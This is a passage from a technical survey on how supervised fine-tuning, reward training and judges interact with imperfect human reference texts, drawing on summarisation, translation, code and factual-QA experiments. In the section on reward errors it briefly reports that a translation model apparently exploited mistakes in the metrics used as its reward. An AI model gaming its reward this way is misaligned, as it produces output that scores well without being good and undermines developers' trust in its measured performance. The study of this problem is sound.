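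If the existing references are poor, a model can write new ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, did this because the scraped summaries in news datasets were such a weak standard. They had two open models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B, write summaries to serve as references. They then checked whether similarity to these references ranked summarisation systems as people had ranked them in three earlier datasets. The table gives the average correlation (Kendall's tau):

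| | Original references | Qwen references | Llama 2 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, relevance | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore, coherence | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L, relevance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-L, coherence | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The new references were much better for measuring relevance, but little or no better for measuring coherence. On XSum, coherence correlations fell for every metric tested. The comparison also doesn't show that model-written references are better than careful human ones, because the original references were scraped.

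Model-written references bring back a form of self-preference, since a system from the same family as the model that wrote the reference may score well just by writing similarly. Xu, Chen and colleagues averaged the scores from their two sets of references to reduce this effect, but averaging doesn't help when a newer system's summary is better than both references.

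## What theory says about imitating imperfect references

If references have a lower average reward than a model's own outputs, the SFT loss determines much of what training on them will do. Suppose many people have each written a reference for the same input $x$. The reference distribution $q(y \mid x)$ is the share of them who wrote $y$. Most real inputs have only one reference, so a model has to estimate these shares from what people wrote for similar inputs.

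### The limit on imitation

Averaged over the references, the loss has two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) + \sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first part depends only on how much the references vary, so training can't change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference distribution to the model. It measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Minimising the SFT loss therefore means minimising this divergence, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. A model that does so perfectly writes each output exactly as often as people do. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the model's average reward is

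$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

which is the references' own average, however good the starting model was.

Suppose an input has three possible outputs, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The starting model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. People write them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.5. Perfect imitation lowers the loss from 0.94 to 0.90 and the average reward from 0.7 to 0.5. A developer who watches only the loss will think the model has improved.

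Stopping early reduces the damage but doesn't reverse it. If training moves the model a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along a straight line from its own distribution to the references', its average reward is $0.7(1-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda$, which falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, and a bad output that the model almost never produces gains probability slowly at first, so the average can rise for a while before it falls.

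### Picking the most likely output

This limit applies to a model that samples outputs with the probabilities it has learned, but a developer can instead have the model always pick its most likely output. Suppose that 70% of references choose the right sense of an ambiguous word and the other 30% make different mistakes. A model that imitates these references perfectly is right 70% of the time if it samples, and every time if it picks its most likely output. But if 60% of the references make the same mistake, picking the most likely output makes the model wrong every time, while sampling would make it right up to 40% of the time.

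Developers control this with a setting called temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ in effect raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the 30% consists of three mistakes at 10% each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the right choice from 70% to 94%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks its most likely option.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which this lets a model earn a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data, which is harder than beating the references' average. The theorems assume that all the experts answer the same range of inputs, that a randomly chosen expert supplies each answer, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit any distribution. At normal temperature, the model's expected reward is then the average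 of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best expert. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best expert if and only if its most likely outputs earn more on average than that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens with a single expert who is right except for random slips. It also happens with several experts who are each perfect in one area and guess at random elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of those areas.

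They tested the idea by training small models on chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data contained the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, which makes sense if each player occasionally blunders where most others would not.

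The third model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because stronger players' moves varied less in the positions that were common enough to measure. But the other two models also stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a model of that size that isn't shown the board.

A model can improve more on its references when their errors are more widely scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, compared with roughly 20% at normal temperature. The wrong answers were spread so thinly that the right one was the most common even without a majority.

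Real errors are seldom this independent, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for majority votes with some shared failures. If each vote is wrong 30% of the time, and in a fifth of cases all the votes are right or wrong together, the majority's error rate approaches 6% as votes are added but never goes below it.

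By this reasoning, a low temperature should remove typos and the occasional dropped "not" from what a model learns, but not habits that most writers share, such as adding facts that the input lacks (as in XSum) or writing uninformative commit messages. It also can't help where the model has memorised a particular faulty reference.

A model can also outperform every individual writer without changing the temperature. If a legal translator and a medical translator each work mostly in their own field, a model that imitates both will be better overall than either. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this can happen only if each writes more often about what they know better. But the model's outputs are still only as good as the average reference, because the good legal and medical translations were already among the references.

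The majority effect is more dependable for a chess move or a short answer than for a paragraph. A sentence might have 1,000 good translations that share 90% of the probability, or 0.09% each. If the model gives 1% to copying the source untranslated, the copy is its most likely output. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that the single most likely output is often poor, and that methods using the whole distribution do better in translation. Models also choose one token at a time, which may not lead to the most likely complete text. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that always choosing the most likely token is guaranteed to find that text if it has more than half the total probability, but few long translations would meet that condition.

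### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

Training on rewards aims at a different distribution. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. Leaving out the input $x$ for brevity, it is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model $p$ to the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. To find the best $p$, define

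$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, $p_0$ cancels:

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first term is a constant and the sum is another KL divergence, so $J$ is highest when $p = p^*$. The best model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that the same formula appears in control theory and in statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

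In the example with three outputs, setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies the starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. That gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79.

| Reward of output | Starting model | After copying references | After maximising reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.35 |

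The average reward nearly doubles. The reference distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so the references' average is no longer a limit.

A smaller $\beta$ would raise the average further, to 1.76 at $\beta = 0.5$. With no penalty at all, the best model would produce only the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite studies in which models trained purely for reward wrote less fluent and less varied text. They argue that the full distribution is useful even in translation, where a single output per input might be acceptable if it really were the best, because the distribution indicates how certain the model is.

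### Outputs that the starting model rarely produces

Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, an output with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare one usually stays rare. If the example had a fourth output with a reward of 3 and a starting probability of one in a million, its probability at $\beta = 1$ would rise only to about seven in a million. A much smaller $\beta$ could in principle make it common, but training would first have to sample it, which would take a million samples on average.

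*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty with response coverage, the average over inputs of 1 divided by the probability of producing a best response. This is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. The simplest selection method draws $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of the $N$ is a best response is at most the coverage divided by $N$. For example, if the best responses to an input have a combined probability of 5%, the coverage for that input is 20, and the bound for 100 samples is 20%. The actual chance of missing is only 0.6%, so the bound is conservative.

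*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows how much worse the problem can get as outputs get longer. It studies a simplified model that earns a reward only if its entire output is correct. If the starting model already has a reasonable chance of success on an input, training can make it reliable fairly quickly. If it does little better than guessing, the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with output length. For example, with two choices at each of 30 steps, only one output in about a billion is correct. Checking each step as the model writes it avoids this, since two tries per step, or 60 in all, are enough. For translation or summarisation, however, it is often unclear whether a partial text will lead to a good output.

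Human references can help even if their average quality is low, because SFT can teach a model to produce text that it would never have found by sampling. This is another reason to use references selectively rather than discard them all.

Training can also lose good outputs that the starting model did produce. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic method for training on rewards, can drive the probability of the best response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. In their example, the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Each update strengthens an output partly in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a rarer and better one. The model eventually recovers, but this may take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty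 weak enough to permit much improvement is also too weak to protect the best response in time. They constructed this example as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the starting model in it with the latest version. With exact optimisation, this would give the same result as a weaker penalty. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ multiply each probability by $e^{r}$ twice, which equals one round at $\beta = 0.5$. The repeated rounds help because each short step is easier for training to complete.

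Researchers disagree about how far training on rewards extends what a model can do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, since starting models often catch up with their trained versions when both can make many attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that either model can outperform the other. The starting model does better if training has left the model unable to produce any correct answer on enough inputs that the starting model can still solve within the allowed attempts. The trained model does better if correct answers were too rare for the starting model to find in that many attempts but training has made them common.

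### Errors in the reward

The formula maximises whatever reward it is given. If a faulty judge gives the worst of the three outputs a reward of 3 instead of 0, the probabilities at $\beta = 1$ become 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12, and the true average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.31. Copying the references would have given an average of 0.5, so training on a sufficiently wrong reward is worse than imitating weak references.

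A stronger penalty limits the damage, but also the possible gain. At $\beta = 5$, the faulty judge lowers the average only to 0.61, and a correct judge would raise it only to 0.83. How much to trust a reward therefore depends on how often it misjudges outputs the model is likely to produce.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model trained on the wrong reward to the one trained on the right reward. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the shortfall is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.03. A judge who is equally generous to every output for the same input does no harm, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change $p^*$. The harm comes from favouring some outputs for the wrong reasons, as several metrics seem to do with literal translations.

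Rewards learned from people introduce further errors. Models can exploit mistakes in a learned reward, as Shy-hunyuan-MT apparently did with the metrics used as its reward. Korbak and colleagues add that the people who label outputs may not represent those who will use the model.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

Training on rewards or preferences is attractive if a person or model that can't write a better output can still recognise one. In Sudoku, the standard example, checking a completed grid takes one pass through its rows, columns and boxes, while filling in an empty one may take a long search. Huang, Block and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given text, but finding its most probable text can be computationally intractable.

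A model might improve by judging its own outputs, even though doing so can't give it new information. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on outputs the model already rates highly. They study the case where the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability. The optimal distribution is then proportional to $p_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$, which works like lowering the temperature over complete outputs. Across several models and tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled outputs often beat choosing the most probable token at each step.

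Sharpening has the same weakness as low temperatures. In the example with three outputs, the starting model's most likely output is the worst. At $\beta = 1$, sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which lowers the average reward from 0.7 to 0.45. Sharpening helps only when the model tends to give better outputs higher probability.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure whether judging helps by reweighting or filtering a model's outputs according to a judge's scores and calculating how much the average true reward rises. They call this rise the generation–verification gap. One of their weightings is $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, as in the formula above. In the example, the gap is +0.65 with correct rewards and −0.39 with the faulty judge.

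In the experiments, models generated 128 answers to each question and judged the answers themselves. On school mathematics, almost no way of judging helped the smallest models. Larger models gained more, relative to how much room they had to improve. On small Sudoku puzzles, selecting answers raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in theory can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. On trivia questions, selecting answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

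Song and colleagues also paired judges and writers of different sizes. The gap grew as the judge became more capable and shrank as the writer improved, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to detect. So for a model that already writes better than its references, a judge that was good enough for an earlier version may no longer be useful. Repeated self-improvement also stopped producing gains after two or three rounds, and models became less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts.

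### When learning to judge helps

The reason to train a separate judge on preference pairs is less obvious. A method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the writing model on the pairs directly, and a judge trained on the same pairs can't contain more information than they do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same model if the judge and the writing model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

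In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained summarisation models by both routes, using the same data, starting model and training method. In one, the model learned directly from the human preference pairs. In the other, a judge trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries per input, and the model learned from the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the results and favoured the route with a judge by 10 to 12 percentage points, a gap that hardly changed with the amount of preference data.

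They tested several explanations, including that fresh samples make training easier. Adding inputs until there were nearly three times as many samples made almost no difference. They favor the explanation that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, so the same data are enough to learn the judge more accurately. Training on the judge's rankings then limits the search to models whose outputs a simple judge would rank highly. Consistent with this, a judge much smaller than the writer picked summaries about as well as a judge the same size as the writer.

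If this explanation is right, using a judge should give no advantage where judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues found little or none in two such cases. When summaries were limited to two words, the judge added about one percentage point at most. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the human reference, it added nothing, because a perfect judge would need enough information to reproduce every reference. Neither test is decisive, since two-word summaries leave little room for improvement and a judge that can't predict the reference will be a poor one. The ROUGE-L result still suggests that rewarding a model for resembling weak references loses the main advantage of using a reward.

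The same study shows that training on preference pairs can amount to imitation. Some methods always label the human reference as the winner and the model's output as the loser. For a simplified version of one such method, SPIN, Swamy and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as SFT's. Preference training can improve on weak references only if it labels the model's output as the winner when that output is better.

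How much this matters relative to SFT is still disputed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, says the relationship between the two kinds of training is under "intense debate", though it also describes a proof that methods with a verifier have an advantage over pure imitation. Two experiments support judging. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained on rewards from a 20-billion-parameter judge scored 84.2 on an instruction-following test, compared with 81.9 for one trained to copy a 120-billion-parameter model. Copying also made the model worse at mathematics. *ReSyn* (2026) had a language model write either answers to problems or rules for checking answers, then used each to compute rewards. Accuracy rose faster with the rules, since the model could write rules for problems that it couldn't solve. Models produced the references in both studies, so the results support the general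 argument but don't show how large the effect is with human references.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on demonstrations of how to diagnose faults in AI training runs, and found almost no benefit from then training it on rewards from an automatic checker. The rewards added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which was not statistically significant, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The reward training lasted only 60 steps, so longer training might have achieved more. But most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample the model produced, so even a perfect judge would have had no better answer to choose in those cases.

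## Fine-tuning experiments that change the references

If supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the average quality of its references, better references should produce a better model. Researchers can test this by changing only the references and keeping the starting model and training procedure the same.

The replacement text usually comes from a language model, which makes the results harder to interpret. It may help because it is better than the human text. It may also help because language models can easily predict each other's writing, so the model being trained has to change less to learn it. Or the text may come from a stronger model whose way of solving problems is worth copying. Only a few of the experiments below separate these explanations.

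### Summaries by larger models

In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two versions of BART, which has about 350 million parameters. They trained one on the original CNN/DM highlights and the other on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, then on at most about 1,000 by GPT-4. They compared each version's summaries of 50 articles with GPT-3.5's, counting a tie as a win for both sides. The version trained on highlights lost by 49 wins to 2, and the version trained on model summaries lost by 35 to 18. Crowd workers who judged 100 articles gave similar results, with the highlights version losing by 87 to 20 and the other by 62 to 41.

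The amount of training data doesn't explain the improvement, because the first version was trained on the whole CNN/DM training set. Length might explain some of it, since the second version's summaries were about 16% longer, and Liu and colleagues note that people and model judges both tend to rate longer summaries higher.

The expert evaluators were the researchers themselves, and their agreement was barely above chance (alpha was 0.044). A 49–2 result is still compatible with a low alpha, because alpha subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly all votes go to one side. The 35–18 result is less reliable, and nobody compared the two versions of BART directly.

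A third version was trained on about 280,000 summaries from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4. It also won 18 comparisons, against 38 for GPT-3.5. Many summaries from the weaker model worked about as well as a few from the stronger one, which makes sense if the main benefit came from removing the highlights.

### Translations that a model selects from its own samples

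*MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar et al., 2023) tested whether a translation model learns more from its own best outputs than from human references. For each source sentence, the model sampled 256 translations, and an automatic rule chose one as the training target.

The simpler rule, QE (quality estimation), picks the translation with the highest score $m$ from a reference-free metric:

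$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in S} m(x, y)$$

The other rule, minimum Bayes risk (MBR), uses a reference-based metric $u$ but lets the samples serve as references for each other. It picks the translation that is most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y' \in S} u(y, y')$$

Suppose there are three samples, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C, and each sample has a similarity of 1 to itself. The average similarities are 0.80 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.63 for C, so the rule picks A. Similar translations raise each other's averages instead of splitting the probability between them. But the rule can still pick a translation with an error that most samples share, and it takes a lot of computation, since 256 samples require about 65,000 comparisons.

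The human references came from old WMT test sets, with 30,426 sentences for English–German and only 1,000 for English–Japanese. The table shows COMET-20 scores on the WMT 2022 test set. Neither rule used this metric.

| Training text | English–German | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.79 | 47.04 |
| Own translations, most likely | 57.08 | 47.04 |
| Own translations, chosen by MBR | 58.02 | – |
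| Own translations, chosen by QE | 59.63 | 51.39 |
| Human references | 60.95 | 50.96 |
| Own translations of 200,000 web sentences, chosen by QE | 60.49 | 53.73 |
| PaLM 2's translations of the same web sentences, chosen by QE | 62.34 | 60.63 |

With the same source sentences, fine-tuning on human references worked clearly better than fine-tuning on model outputs in German and slightly worse in Japanese. The German result is more convincing because it rests on thirty times as many sentences, and because Finkelstein and colleagues warn that COMET-20 may favour models tuned towards related metrics. It is also unsurprising, since the student was a translation model with 375 million parameters, and careful human translations were probably better than most of what it could write.

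Training on the model's most likely translations never helped. In Japanese, the best checkpoint was the one before any training. The most likely translations are about as predictable to the model as text can be, so training text evidently has to be selected for something besides predictability to improve a model.

The study concludes that training on translations by PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, beats training on human references. But PaLM 2 had an advantage in that comparison because it translated 200,000 sentences, far more than had human references, and had also been fine-tuned on those references. When the student was trained on its own translations, switching to the larger set raised its German score by 0.86, which is a rough estimate of how much the extra sentences helped. PaLM 2's lead over the references in German was 1.39, so most of it might disappear with equal amounts of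 text. In Japanese, the lead was 9.67 and the larger set added only 2.34, so PaLM 2's translations were probably better training data there, at least compared with 1,000 references.

Professional evaluators scored some of the German systems with MQM, where lower scores are better. Training on human references reduced the starting model's score from 1.422 to 1.183. A second round of training on the model's own selected translations reduced it to 1.099, and using PaLM 2's translations for the second round instead reduced it to 1.085. Every fine-tuned system in this evaluation was trained on human references first, so the results support adding model translations to human references but don't test using model translations alone.

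### Code with the smells removed

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited human references instead of replacing them. They started with 450,000 Python functions from GitHub projects. SonarQube found about 203,000 code smells in these functions, and a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrote the affected parts and removed 91.6% of the smells. About two thirds of these were names that broke a convention, which means many of the edits only changed a name.

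They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the cleaned ones. To measure correctness, they removed one line from a function, had the model fill it in, and ran the project's tests. They also counted the code smells that SonarQube reported in 1,000 newly written functions.

| | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines passing tests, starting model | 75.0% | 73.0% | 81.6% |
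| After training on original code | 73.1% | 66.4% | 78.7% |
| After training on cleaned code | 78.9% | 74.2% | 88.3% |
| Smells, starting model | 152 | 137 | 126 |
| After training on original code | 159 | 167 | 154 |
| After training on cleaned code | 62 | 34 | 26 |

Training on the original code made all three models worse on both measures. This is the clearest example in code of references degrading a model. The drop in smells after cleaning is unsurprising, because SonarQube both guided the cleaning and measured the result.

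The improvement in correctness is harder to explain. In 50 projects with working tests, only 91.3% of the edits preserved the code's behaviour, so cleaning made some of the references less correct. At that rate, cleaning the whole dataset would have introduced more than 15,000 faulty edits. Clearer names may still make code easier to learn from. But the improvement may also come from style, because a language model rewrote part of the text in its own style, and that model was from the same family as two of the three students. Having the same model rewrite the code without removing any smells would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Xue and colleagues did not try that.

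### Correct references that teach new facts

A reference can do harm even when it is correct and better than anything the model would have written. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, they tested what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct.

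The table gives accuracy on test questions about other facts. Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Long training means 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | Early stopping | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Most likely answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% |
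| Only random samples ever correct | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions in the category it knew best, compared with 95.6% after early stopping. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so early stopping prevents most of the harm. When the training set mixed both kinds, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped early.

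Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts test accuracy well. If $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

When half of a training set is known and half is unknown, a model that learns only the known half reaches about 40.6% accuracy. Learning the unknown half as well lowers accuracy to 36.4%.

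The best facts to train on were those the model knew but did not always get right. A developer who chose the most predictable references would have picked the facts in the first row of the table and missed these, which are in the second row.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that unknown facts do harm mainly by interfering with a model's existing knowledge about similar things. A popular alternative explanation is that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for may learn to guess in general. The experiments taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to wrong answers about real cities like Milan, and the damage grew with the number of facts. Learning the same kind of fact about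 random codes did almost no damage, even with a million facts. If the harm came from learning to guess, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage.

In that case, changing the training can prevent much of the harm while keeping the references. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from another version of itself. They trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. During further training, they added a penalty to the SFT loss for moving the model's probabilities away from the copy's. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on known facts outside the training set by about 15 percentage points from its peak, and the penalty reduced this drop to about 2 points. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as it did with ordinary SFT.

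Ordinary SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, also lowered factual accuracy. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with the penalty. New facts are therefore a problem in model-written references as well as human ones.

### Dropping the most surprising references

Human references often contain facts that are in neither the input nor the model's knowledge, as in XSum. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, examined 300 titles from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines. They found that 35% contained facts that were not in the article text. In one example, the text says Microsoft is unveiling a new system, and the title adds that this will happen on Thursday.

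Such titles are hard to predict. Their average loss was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that follow from the text, and more than 80% of the titles with a loss above 40 contained new facts. Kang and Hashimoto therefore proposed loss truncation. They first train the model normally, so that its losses become informative. They then use the last 10,000 examples to estimate the cutoff for the top fraction $c$ of losses, and skip every example above it.

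Crowd workers rated each title's faithfulness, meaning how much of its information was in the article. Titles from a model trained on human titles with the new method scored 3.79 on average, compared with 3.63 for human titles and 3.51 for the best titles from an ordinarily trained model.

Some of the improvement came from a second step, which for this test sampled many titles and used only the 10% to which the model assigned the highest probability. The crowd workers did not rate the factual accuracy of titles from loss truncation alone. The second step also made the titles far less varied, reducing the measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12.

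Loss truncation discards many good references. Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6 for Gigaword, so the model skipped about 60% of the titles in the second stage. If 35% of titles contain new facts, at least two fifths of the skipped titles did not have this fault. Discarding them is acceptable with a dataset as large as Gigaword. It would not be worthwhile with a few thousand expensive translations, where the most surprising one might be a mistake or the best in the set.

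### Better text or more predictable text

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tried to separate the quality of references from their predictability. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. The three-token reference in the first section has a total loss of 1.02, so its loss per token is 0.34 and its perplexity is about 1.4. If the model gave every reference token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2.

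In one study, researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on datasets of mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, using up to 1,000 examples from each. Human solutions had higher perplexity than solutions from any model tested. Training on GPT-4's answers gave better results than training on human answers in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and training on Claude 3.5's answers gave better results in nine.

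The table gives Mistral's accuracy after training on different versions of the answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ECQA contains multiple-choice questions with explanations.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human solutions | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4's solutions | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |
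| Human solutions, expanded by GPT-4 | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.0% |
| Human solutions, rewritten by Mistral | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Mistral's answers, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |

Neither greater accuracy nor more detail explains GPT-4's advantage in mathematics. GPT-4 worked from the questions alone, so some of its solutions were presumably wrong. The expanded human solutions were longer than GPT-4's but worked less well.

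Mistral's rewriting is the most informative test because it involves no stronger model. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 7.6 points over the human originals, almost half of the 16.3 points gained from GPT-4's solutions. It used only 73.7% of the examples, because Ren and colleagues discarded rewrites with wrong final answers. In algebra, only 24% of the rewrites passed this check, and training on them gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. On ECQA, the rewrites raised accuracy by one point.

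The expanded and rewritten human solutions gave almost the same result on GSM8K, although GPT-4 writes far better than Mistral. So GPT-4's advantage may come more from how it solves a problem than from how it words the solution.

Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, and compared training on versions with low and high perplexity. The low-perplexity version gave better results in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. The two versions share a writer and an intended meaning, but they may differ in quality as well as predictability. For Claude, the results for the low-perplexity version are identical to those for its original answers in all six cases, so that version was probably the original and the other a paraphrase of it. Paraphrasing a mathematical solution can make it clumsier or introduce mistakes.

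Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better training text. Mistral's answers with GPT-4's corrections had an average perplexity of 2.5 across five datasets, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4's own answers, but the two were about equally useful. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues that perplexity is an imperfect measure because a model may be very familiar with an idea but still assign a low probability to each of the many ways of wording it.

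Mistral scored 68.0% on ECQA after fine-tuning on human text and 58.6% after fine-tuning on its own answers. A multiple-choice answer can be right by luck, and Ren and colleagues found that many of Mistral's correct choices came with unsound reasoning. Checking the final answer did not remove these examples, whereas the human explanations were sound.

These results suggest that experiments with model-written references make the human references look worse than they are. Rewording the same human solutions gives part of the gain, perhaps as much as half in school mathematics.

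### Restating references in the model's own words

A model also forgets less when it learns from predictable text. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on human explanations from ECQA, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 25.8%. Training on GPT-4's explanations instead raised it to 46.2%. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that forgetting comes from a mismatch between the training text and the model's own probabilities. The experiment with invented places suggests that this explanation is incomplete. "Greece" is no more predictable as the location of a random code than as the location of Bergadena, but only training on Bergadena caused much forgetting.

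Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the rewriting idea more widely. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat each instruction with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. They then trained the model on these responses, but used the original reference when a response failed a check, for example when its final answer to a math problem differed from the reference answer.

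| Training data and test | Starting model | Original references | Rewritten references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 19.6% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| School mathematics | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| Programming | 13.4% | 18.9% | 18.3% |

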